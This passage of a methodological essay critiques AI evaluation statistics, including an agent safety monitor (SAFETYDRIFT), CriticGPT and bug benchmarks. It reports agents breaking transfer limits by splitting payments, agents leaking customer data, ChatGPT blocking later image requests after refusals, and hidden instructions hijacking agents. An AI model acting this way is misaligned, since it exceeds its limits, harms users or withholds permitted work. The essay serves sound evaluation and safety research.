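However, the size of the difference doesn't show what caused it. Unlike the controls, the triggered sessions included an uploaded photo, a request to remove a watermark and two refusals, and they were also longer. DeVilling attributes the block to "a single copyright-related refusal", but every triggered session had two refusals, and no session had a photo without a refusal. Another 3,000 sessions of the same two kinds wouldn't settle the cause, but ten that began with an ordinary photo and a harmless question about it would help separate the effect of the photo from that of the refusals.

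### Test materials are a sample too

All 30 triggered sessions used the same photo and the same two opening requests. They show how often ChatGPT blocks later pictures after that opening. DeVilling also warns more broadly that, for professionals who discuss copyrighted material and generate their own images in the same chat, one discussion can disable image generation for the rest of the session. How often that happens depends on how triggers vary, and the study tried only one.

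Suppose, hypothetically, that the block follows 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between triggers. If a researcher tries m triggers in r sessions each, the variance of the estimated average is:

V = B/m + W/(m × r)

B is the variance between triggers, here 0.04, and W is the average variance between sessions with the same trigger, here 0.12. Thirty sessions with one trigger give a standard error of 21 points, and 3,000 sessions reduce it only to 20. Spreading thirty sessions across thirty triggers gives a standard error of 7 points. More sessions per trigger reduce only the W term, and B can't be estimated from a single trigger.

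Even if DeVilling's trigger were a random draw from all possible triggers, one success out of one would give an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the share of triggers that cause the block. But it wasn't a random draw, because DeVilling chose the two-step opening after seeing that it reliably produced a refusal.

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised research on language for generalising from a few chosen words without allowing for differences between words. Chang and Lane (2016), in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, explain Clark's most troubling result, that if the analysis ignores those differences, the chance of a false positive approaches 1 as researchers add subjects. Any two lists of words differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the theory, and with enough subjects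 that difference becomes statistically significant.

Chang and Lane illustrate this with invented ratings from six people, three of whom taste three flavours of ice cream while the others taste three flavours of cake. They made two versions of the data. Each person's average rating is the same in both, so the usual analysis gives p = 0.024 for each version. In the first version, every ice cream scores higher than every cake. In the second, one cake scores 8.0, as high as the best ice cream, while the other two score about 2. When the analysis allows for differences between flavours, p stays at 0.024 in the first version but rises to 0.38 in the second.

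DeVilling rightly points out that both groups received the same picture requests in the same order, so the order alone can't explain the difference. But as the psychologist Jeroen Raaijmakers (quoted by Chang and Lane) stressed, matching the materials makes a comparison fair without showing that the result would hold for other materials.

Results from real data can change just as much as those from the invented ratings. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 faces and three simple shapes. In the usual analysis, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded much more strongly to faces than to shapes, with an estimated difference 26 times its standard error. Treating the pictures as a sample of possible pictures reduced that ratio to 2.8. The same adjustment reduced the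 average ratio by only 4% for an arithmetic task that drew on more than 7,000 problems, but by 45% for a language task that used the same six stimuli for nearly everyone.

This also affects study planning. Westfall, Kenny and Judd argue in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* that conventional power calculations go wrong because they leave out variation between stimuli. DeVilling's calculation also leaves it out. Westfall and colleagues note that with very few stimuli, even thousands of subjects may not be enough to detect an effect that holds across stimuli.

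Language-model benchmarks have the same weakness. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark contains 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems, made by changing names and numbers. Its creators reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with an analysis that treated the 5,000 variants as coming from only 100 problems. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change, even before correction for testing 20 models.

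### Why psychophysics can rely on two or three observers

Some fields have done very well with tiny samples. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, note that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that vision studies often report just two or three observers. They argue that larger samples can't make up for weak measurement, weak theory or poor experimental control. They also acknowledge that people remember the small studies that succeeded.

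These experiments have few participants but many observations of each. A vision researcher might vary the contrast of a pattern in small steps, test each observer many times at every step, and compare the resulting curve with a mathematical prediction. Each observer is then a replication of the whole experiment. This works partly because observers differ little on such measurements and because the theory predicts results at untested contrasts.

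Like a psychophysics experiment, DeVilling's study tested one system repeatedly under tight control. But it tested only one trigger, and no theory predicts what a different trigger would do. A study closer to psychophysics might vary the number of messages between the refusal and the next picture request, or how closely the requested picture resembled the photo.

AI models can also differ from one another far more than observers in a vision laboratory do. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, let two models transfer money but limited each transaction to $1,000 and banned splitting payments to get around the limit. On ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the rules 63% of the time, and Mistral 7B never did. Testing only one of these models, however many times, would have given a very misleading idea of the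 other.

### Repeated runs at temperature zero

Yu and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Under ideal conditions, rerunning a prompt at this setting produces the same answer and adds no information.

They sensibly spread their 1,500 runs over 250 prompts, 50 in each of five categories. Each prompt was run once on both models in three settings: without tools, with tools that allowed forbidden transfers, and with tools that blocked them. Even so, some of their sample sizes may be too large. They give N = 100 for one model's results in a category of 50 prompts, apparently by pooling the two settings with tools, and they state that the model receives identical observations in both. If it also behaved identically, the 100 runs would contain only 50 independent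 results, and the margin of error around a violation rate of 85% would be about 10 points instead of 7. However, they give an example of one prompt on which its behaviour differed, with the model splitting a payment in one setting and trying to send it whole in the other.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a medical agent orders the same tests and drugs each time it sees the same case. They ran the study at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7 because, at temperature zero on their own computer, 20 identical calls always gave identical text. A fixed random seed would not have helped, because all five runs would then repeat the same draw. When other requests ran at the same time, 4 of 12 test settings at temperature zero gave more than one answer, because shared processing slightly changes the arithmetic.

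Commercial services usually do share their machines among users, and repeated runs on them can vary even at temperature zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models acting as judges reversed their verdicts 2.8% and 7.9% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 13% to 14% at temperature one. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers long programming tasks, success rates varied between runs at least as much at temperature zero as at higher temperatures.

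Researchers can check how much their repeated runs add. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a planned experiment on governing AI agents, with a temperature of 0.1 and ten seeds per condition. Ruan and Zhang plan to estimate how many independent runs the ten are equivalent to, and to add seeds if the estimate is below eight.

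## A monitor tested on 40 hand-written agent tasks

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran a much broader test than DeVilling, who tried a single trigger. Their paper, *SAFETYDRIFT*, evaluates a monitor that tries to predict an AI agent's safety violations. They wrote 40 tasks and ran an agent on them 357 times. In the 72 runs they kept for testing, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs, while the best alternative caught 57.9% of violations. But a rule based only on task type would probably have matched the monitor's score exactly.

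The tasks fall into four categories of ten: research and communication (such as writing to clients), data handling (such as exporting a database), system administration, and code debugging. Claude Sonnet attempted each task five to ten times in a simulated environment with files of varying sensitivity. The tasks offered opportunities for violations, but the agent's actions determined whether one occurred. These violations are therefore closer to natural ones than violations written into a record. The data include 171 safe runs, and the paper gives confidence intervals for its main results.

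### From actions to a probability

The monitor is meant to catch violations that build up over several steps. For example, an agent may read customer records, save them to a working file, and then email a summary that still contains the raw records. Each step can look harmless on its own.

After every action, the monitor updates three facts about the run: the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules convert these facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A run becomes violated, and stays that way, if the agent has seen sensitive data or credentials, has used a network tool, and takes an action that can't be undone.

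Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often runs moved from one level to another in 285 training runs. From the mild level, for instance, 13% of steps led straight to a violation, 13% led to the elevated level and 74% stayed at mild. They treated these shares as the probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the current one. Since 7% of steps from the elevated level led to a violation, the probability of going from mild to violated within two steps is:

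0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

Continuing to five steps gives about 46%. The monitor uses separate probabilities for each task category, so it must know the category in advance. It looks up the probability of a violation within the next few steps and intervenes if that exceeds a threshold, which can also differ by category. It might block the action or ask a person to approve it.

| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Estimated probability of a violation within five steps |
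|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% from every level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from every level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from every level |

### A rule that looks only at the category

Task category alone accounts for about 76% of the variance in whether a run contains a violation. A trivial baseline that flags every communication and data-handling task, and no others, would catch 180 of the 186 violations across all 357 runs and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs.

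The paper does not break the test set down by category, but it describes the 20% sample as stratified by category and by whether a violation occurred. Dividing 72 runs in those proportions and rounding to whole runs gives 20 violating communication runs, 16 violating and 4 safe data-handling runs, and 2 violating and 30 safe runs from the two technical categories. These add up to 38 violating and 34 safe runs, which matches the paper's totals. The category rule would catch 36 of the 38 violating runs (94.7%) and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe ones (11.8%).

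| Method | Violations caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |
| Flag all communication and data-handling tasks | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |
| Flag all communication tasks only | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 0 of 34 (0%) |
| Keyword search | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 19 of 34 (55.9%) |
| Language model judging one step at a time | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
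| The same judge, shown three recent steps | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |

The second and third rows are calculated from published counts, and matching totals don't prove that the monitor and the rule flag the same runs, but the monitor's probabilities suggest that they mostly do. Dhodapkar and Pishori find the best trade-off at thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5. Every data-handling probability is above that range, and every technical one is far below it. Communication runs exceed it once they reach the mild level, and no run in the training data reached a violation without first leaving the safe level. If all four categories shared a threshold in that range, the monitor would flag every data-handling run, whatever the agent did, and would never flag a technical one.

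None of the paper's other experiments includes a category-only baseline or answers the objection. Having the monitor also remember the previous risk level did not change its detection or false-alarm rates, as one would expect if the category largely determined the results. Another experiment removed each of the three tracked facts in turn and measured how well the model predicted the next risk level. Removing data sensitivity raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.9%. No experiment removed the category, and no baseline used it, although the paper stresses that risk depends heavily on the type of task.

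The baselines had another disadvantage. Every violation requires a network tool, and the keyword search flags network tools, so it should have flagged nearly every violating run by the time of the violation. Its 44.7% therefore seems to count only flags raised beforehand, and the paper does say that it often flags too late. The language-model judge had to classify the current action as a violation or not, which is a different task from forecasting one. If late flags also counted as misses for the judge, it would have received no credit for correctly identifying the violating step.

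The monitor could still be useful for timing. It gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning, whereas the category rule would flag a task before the agent had done anything. But to be more useful than a list of risky task types, the monitor would have to distinguish safe runs from violating ones within a category. Only data handling has enough of both to test this, and the test set has only four safe data-handling runs. If the monitor flagged none of those four, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 60%.

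### Telling apart runs of the same task

The same problem has occurred in research on predicting when agents will fail at their tasks. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor that assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it uses no information from the runs themselves. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

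The same pattern appeared in 80,036 runs of coding agents, where a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks. A predictor that read the first five turns of each run scored 0.69 overall but only 0.54 within tasks. In a collection covering 17 models and ten domains, the closest equivalent to the category rule was a predictor that used only a task's domain and difficulty tier. It scored 0.83, which was 0.13 higher than the predictor that read the runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested monitors released by other teams and found similarly weak early signals within tasks, although the signals were stronger later in a run and for weaker models.

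These studies concern failed tasks, which may be harder to foresee than data leaks. Still, the recommendation to report how well a monitor separates runs of the same task, alongside its overall score, applies here too. Knowing which tasks are risky is useful for deciding where to require human approval, but deciding whether to stop a particular run requires information about that run.

Trivial rules have exposed other weak tests. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied tools that identify the step at which an agent's run went wrong. On their data, always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time, because in most failures the agent gave up and the labels put the error at that point. They recommend reporting only the gain over the best such rule. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks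 in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). The newer benchmark *MultiVerse* (2026) includes this control, and its do-nothing agent passes none of 397 tasks.

### Runs of one task in both training and test sets

Dhodapkar and Pishori assigned individual runs, rather than whole tasks, to the training and test sets. If each run has a one-in-five chance of going to the test set and a task has five runs, the chance that a test run has no other runs of its task in the training set is about 0.2%. With ten runs, the chance is even smaller. The test therefore measures performance on new attempts at familiar tasks, while a company installing the monitor would mostly give it new tasks.

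This overlap, usually called leakage, can produce an apparent improvement where there is none. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) tested whether a map of the dependencies between steps in a run helps predict failure. On one set of 600 runs from 35 tasks, the map raised the AUROC by 0.085 when runs of the same task could appear in both the training and test data. When Zhao kept all runs of a task together, the map lowered the AUROC by 0.011. On another set, the same change reduced the gain from 0.046 to 0.028.

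Leakage should affect Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor less, because a small table of probabilities for each category can't memorise individual tasks. But each table is based on only ten tasks, all written by the same authors. The 85% probability for communication tasks might be quite different with ten other tasks, and splitting the data by run can't show whether it would be. Training on eight tasks per category and testing on the other two would begin to show this, especially if repeated with different tasks left out.

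Splitting by run is common. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of agent failures, deliberately splits its data so that every task in the test set also appears in training. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 12,536 generated records in which hidden instructions may hijack an agent, has every task template in its training, validation and test sets. The paper says this split tests generalisation to new records but not to new tasks. It also warns that a detector could learn which names tend to appear in attacks, because the invented users and companies in the records came from separate pools in four of the five domains. By contrast, *OwlSight* (2026), a monitor of models' written reasoning, grouped related examples before splitting the data and kept each group on one side of the split.

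### Labels from the monitor's own rules

A more serious problem is that the monitor is scored against labels produced by its own method. Dhodapkar and Pishori labeled 85% of steps using fixed rules about tools and files and the rest using a language model, and the monitor classifies actions the same way. Twelve rules then determine whether a run counts as a violation, and the monitor uses those same rules to track risk. The test therefore measures how well the monitor predicts its own classifier's output a few steps later.

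Any mistake in the rules affects both sides, so it does not count as an error. The classifier can detect that an agent sent an email after reading customer records, but not whether the agent removed the private details first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks, where all 100 runs count as violations. If an agent sanitised an email properly, the monitor would still get credit for predicting a leak, and a judge that read the email and correctly approved it would be marked as missing a violation.

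The rules can also miss harm. An agent that deletes the only copy of a backup without using the network can't reach the violated level, which may partly explain why administration and debugging tasks look so safe. Conversely, an agent that downloads a public manual, reads a customer file and permanently deletes a temporary file meets the rule for a violation, even though no data has left the company. It has used the network, seen sensitive data and done something irreversible.

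Dhodapkar and Pishori reviewed a sample of labels themselves and concluded that the fixed rules had been applied correctly and that the language model's labels were reasonable. Their review checks whether the rules worked as written, but it doesn't show how often independent reviewers would see a violation. Automatic labels can differ widely from human judgment. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. Their automatic detector recorded a check if the agent repeated the calculation, but agents often just replaced the wrong number with the right one, which the detector missed. Agreement between the detector's labels and human review, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

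Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when the test under study helps to determine the final diagnosis, researchers overestimate both how many sick patients it finds and how many healthy ones it clears. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that reads dental X-rays, notes that expert labels based on the same X-ray are a fair standard for claiming that the software finds what experts see there, but not for claiming that it detects the disease. Similarly, Dhodapkar and Pishori's results are reasonable evidence that simple counts can forecast a rule-based risk level, but much weaker evidence about real leaks.

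Developers can take some precautions even when they must write their own test for a tool. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a tool that checks agents' actions before they run, warns of "self-refereeing", where a benchmark reflects the strengths of the system built alongside it. The tool's developers kept rules tailored to made-up test domains, such as evil.com, out of the version for real use. They also added 630 scenarios in areas their first benchmark had left out, and invited others to write scenarios and dispute the labels.

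### How many independent runs there are

The design effect measures how much the similarity between repeated runs of a task increases the variance of an average, compared with the same number of independent runs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per case, and ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between cases. The design effect ranges from 1, when ρ is 0 and runs of the same case are no more alike than runs of different cases, to m, when ρ is 1 and every run of a case gives the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs.

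Suppose a developer runs each of 30 cases ten times and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 36.6 independent runs. Running each case 100 times would raise that number only to 37.4.

A ρ of 0.8 is high but plausible. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents on the same questions up to 64 times and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information. For a monitor, the relevant ρ measures how consistently the monitor itself succeeds or fails across runs of the same task, and it has to be estimated from the monitor's verdicts.

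*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the formula against real results on GSM-Symbolic, the benchmark of variants of school mathematics problems. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between samples. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals then contained the right value only about half the time. The estimated ρ was 0.74, so the formula gives a design effect of 7.7. Widening the intervals by its square root, 2.8, raised their coverage to 93%.

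The published counts for data-handling tasks give some idea of ρ in Dhodapkar and Pishori's study. Each of the ten tasks must have had ten runs, since that was the maximum and there were 100 in all. In a comparison with another model, the paper reports a violation rate of 60% for five of these tasks. If that covers all 50 of their runs, 30 contained violations, so the other five tasks must account for 50 violations in 50 runs. If these observed rates are the true rates, ρ is between 0.25, if each of the first five tasks led to a violation 60% of the time, and 1, if three of them always did and two never did.

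With ten runs per task, those values mean that the 100 data-handling runs provide as much information as 10 to 31 independent runs. If all 100 runs were independent, the interval around the 80% violation rate would be 71% to 87%. It widens to 63% to 90% with 31 independent runs and to 49% to 94% with ten.

The test set has fewer repetitions, so its intervals change less. With about two test runs per task and a ρ of 0.8 for the monitor's verdicts, the design effect is 1.8, and the 38 violating runs carry about as much information as 21 independent runs. The published interval for the detection rate widens from 83–99% to roughly 77–99%, and the one for false alarms widens from 5–27% to roughly 3–33%. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that the bottom of their published detection interval is above the top of the best judge's, which is 72%. With the same adjustment, the top of the judge's interval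 would rise to about 76%, leaving a gap of only about one percentage point.

Even these wider intervals apply only if the four categories stay in the same proportions. If the monitor acts like the category rule, its false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs that come from data-handling tasks. That share was 4 in 34 here, but it would be 100% at a company that used agents only for data handling and zero at one that used them only for debugging.

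## Planted and naturally occurring errors compared: OpenAI's code critic and medical tests

Dhodapkar and Pishori's agent committed its own violations, but many developers write the violations for their tests by hand. Handwritten violations may be easier to catch than natural ones. Running the same tool on both kinds can test this, and OpenAI did so in 2024 with a model that reviews code. Researchers in medicine and software testing have made similar comparisons.

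### CriticGPT on inserted and natural bugs

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on ratings from contractors who compare and score its answers. If a contractor overlooks a mistake, training can reward the model for making it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an attempt to help contractors notice more mistakes by using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and the code ChatGPT wrote in reply, then lists the problems it finds.

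OpenAI tested CriticGPT on two sets of faulty code. For the first, contractors added a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. In one example, a function that should return several separate lists instead returns the same list several times, so changing one changes them all. OpenAI asked the contractors to run a critic on the edited code three times and try a subtler bug if the critic caught the first one every time. Although OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critic and the researchers to find.

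The second set contained bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers. An earlier rater had given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear fault in it.

The inserted bugs were more severe on average. They were also harder for people to find, so planting errors doesn't always make a test easier.

Part of this difference comes from how OpenAI collected the natural bugs. People had already caught all of them, so the set left out bugs that people tend to miss. The team found signs of such missed errors in ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", though most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT named a problem in one of them, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.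 The difference between the two percentages doesn't measure how much the critique helped, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group.

### A harder test that still favoured the critic

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 62.8% of the time on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues give a 69% interval of 60.5% to 65.1% for the natural-bug figure. The usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 58% to 67%, which is still well below 80%.

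So the inserted bugs were harder for people to find, yet CriticGPT compared better with human reviewers on them than on natural bugs. One likely reason is that a person had already found every natural bug in the test, which favours human reviewers. Another is that most of CriticGPT's training data came from the same bug-inserting procedure as the first test set. Before the team added a search step that lengthened its critiques, CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues explain that it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted.

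CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. They note that some people could surely beat the models.

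Both models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT, and contractors working with CriticGPT did it less often than CriticGPT alone. But the models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a long list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. A test that counts only planted bugs caught would give the highest score to the longest list, much as a program that flagged everything would have scored well in the 30-case pilot.

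Another experiment used natural errors identified by automated tests, so no person had to notice them first. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that had passed the tests and one that had failed, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. The problems were deliberately hard and this critic lacked the later search step, so the result is weak evidence about everyday code. But it suggests that the natural bugs in the main test were among the easier ones for a critic to find, as well as for people.

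McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs differ a good deal from ChatGPT's own errors, but they had practical reasons for using them. Contractors who knew where the bug was agreed much more often about which critique was better, and critics trained without inserted bugs did worse in automated tests on both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that the work covered only errors that a reviewer can point to in one place, while real mistakes can be spread across an answer.

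### What OpenAI measured next

OpenAI trained its later code reviewer as part of its GPT-5-Codex models, and the reviewer can search a whole codebase and run code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the company says CriticGPT influenced this work but wasn't suitable for practical deployment. This time the team had people judge the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and also measured its results in daily use. By October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

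That percentage comes from real work rather than planted bugs, but it is closer to a measure of precision than of detection. A programmer can ignore a correct comment or accept a pointless one, and the figure leaves out bugs that the reviewer misses. To estimate detection, Trębacz and colleagues used problems that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. They point out that a reviewer gets no credit in such a test for finding a genuine problem that nobody had found before, a limitation that natural test sets often share.

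### Severe cases and healthy controls

Medical researchers have measured how much the choice of cases can inflate a test's apparent accuracy. A quick way to evaluate a diagnostic test is to try it on patients who clearly have the disease and on healthy volunteers. But doctors use the test on people with worrying symptoms, some of whom have a mild form of the disease and others a different illness that resembles it. The resulting error is called spectrum bias because the study covers only the two ends of the spectrum of patients.

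Suppose a test detects 90% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. It wrongly flags 5% of healthy volunteers and 10% of patients who have similar symptoms from another cause. At a clinic where half the patients with the disease have the mild form, the test detects 80% of cases. The table's last column gives the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the test flags someone with the disease divided by the odds that it flags someone without it.

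| Sick people in the study | People without the disease | Detected | Wrongly flagged | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases only | Healthy volunteers | 90% | 5% | 171 |
| Severe cases only | Patients with similar symptoms | 90% | 10% | 81 |
| Severe and mild cases | Healthy volunteers | 80% | 5% | 76 |
| Severe and mild cases | Patients with similar symptoms | 80% | 10% | 36 |

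The test is the same in every row, but the odds ratio in the first row is 4.75 times that in the last. Leaving out mild cases multiplies the odds ratio by 2.25, and using healthy volunteers multiplies it by about 2.1.

A monitor for coding agents can score higher for the same two reasons. Its planted violations might all be blatant, like the severe cases, and its harmless records might show an agent that only reads files, like the healthy volunteers. A harmless record comparable to a patient with similar symptoms but without the disease would show an agent deleting a backup that its user had asked it to delete.

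*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) measured the bias by comparing studies with and without particular flaws, using 184 studies of 218 tests. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). If a test really detects 80% of sick patients and clears 80% of the others, a threefold increase would make both figures appear to be about 87%.

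A later and larger repetition, with 487 studies from other meta-analyses, found a ratio of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the result is compatible with no inflation. Only five of the studies had this design. They came from two meta-analyses, one of a blood test for bacterial infection, where the inflation was severe, and one of a questionnaire about alcohol, where it was much smaller.

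The ratio can also miss a bias altogether. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it stays near one when a flaw's effects on detection and false alarms cancel out. In the example above, a study that found 90% detection and 20% false alarms would have the same odds ratio, 36, as one that found 80% and 10%.

More recent reviews don't all find that using healthy controls makes a test look more accurate. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* covers software used to detect dying bone in hip images. The pooled odds ratio was 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls had other diseases, the reverse of what spectrum bias would produce. But the studies also used different software on different patients, and with only twelve studies, those differences could easily outweigh the effect of the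 controls.

In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out four studies with separate control groups did not materially change the overall accuracy. The estimated detection rate in the remaining five studies was 80%, with an interval from 59% to 92%, so this comparison could have missed a moderate bias. For a blood marker of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the difference was in the expected direction. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reports an area under the curve (the AUROC measure used for failure predictors) of 0.90 in six trials with healthy people among the controls and 0.85 in four without. The reviewers called these results similar but did not test the difference.

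### Bugs injected into software

Software engineers have a closer equivalent of planted violations. They often test bug-finding tools on programs with automatically injected bugs, because real bugs with known causes are scarce. One such tool is a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with injected bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time.

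The fuzzers found most of the injected bugs in many of the programs, but none of the 50 or more real bugs already reported in the same software. This contrast overstates how much harder the real bugs are to find. Most of them become visible only with a special memory checker, which the experiments did not use. The 17 real bugs examined in one program, tcpdump, could be triggered only with command-line options that the experiments did not use either. Some of the programs had also been fuzzed for years, which had probably removed the easiest real bugs.

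The position of the bugs gives better evidence. In the three programs that contained known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs lay at most one step away from code that the fuzzers reached easily. This is because the injector runs the program on a sample input and places bugs along the path the input takes. In one of the programs, every injected bug was that close, but the fuzzers could reach two real bugs only by passing through at least two functions outside the easily reached code.

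The injected bugs also had a recognisable form. Many crashed the program only if part of the input matched a particular number, which the injector had written into the code. A widely used fuzzer called AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs in day-long runs. When Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in each program, it found 655. The list contained the numbers that set off the bugs, so AFL no longer had to guess them.

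More complicated triggers helped less than expected. Some bugs were triggered only when three numbers in the input satisfied an equation, such as the product of two of them minus the third equaling a fixed value. Several fuzzers set two of the numbers to 0 or 1, which left an equation that a solver could handle easily.

Bundt and colleagues still think abandoning synthetic bugs would be simplistic, because they make large, cheap comparisons possible. They recommend placing the bugs further from easily reached code and giving them more realistic triggers. Their experiment can't show whether the fuzzers that find the most synthetic bugs also find the most real ones, because no fuzzer found any of the real bugs.

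He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) did get a usable comparison in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, using models that predict whether code contains a bug. One model looked for places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. It was almost perfect on a test with randomly injected bugs and an equal amount of clean code. Replacing the injected bugs with real ones from public code lowered recall (the detection rate) by 56% and precision by 7%. Adding a realistic amount of clean code then cut precision to 3%.

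The two steps show separate faults in the original test. Its bugs were too easy, which mostly affected detection. It also had far too little clean code, which hid the false alarms. The test data that He and colleagues built for this type of bug has about 180 clean functions for every buggy one.

Synthetic bugs were still useful for training. He and colleagues got their best results by training a model first on about 150,000 injected bugs and then on a few hundred real ones among plenty of clean code. Leaving out either stage made the model worse. But they evaluated their detectors only on real bugs, because results on synthetic ones don't reflect practical use.

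### Safety prompts from people and from models

Language models now write many of the prompts that evaluators use to test other models, and the instructions they get can matter more than whether a person or a model writes the prompts. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of prompt on medical advice and self-harm. The first kind came from published, human-written datasets. A model wrote the second kind from general instructions. For the third, a model used a detailed list of topics, supplemented with countries and social groups taken from published documents about real harms.

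Rashid and colleagues gave the prompts to four chatbots and had another model judge the replies. A medical reply failed if it contained no warning or disclaimer, and a self-harm reply failed if the judge found it harmful or risky. The table shows the published failure rates averaged across the four chatbots.

| Source of the prompts | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23.6% | 7.9% |
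| A model with general instructions | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| A model with detailed topics and sources | 29.8% | 16.5% |

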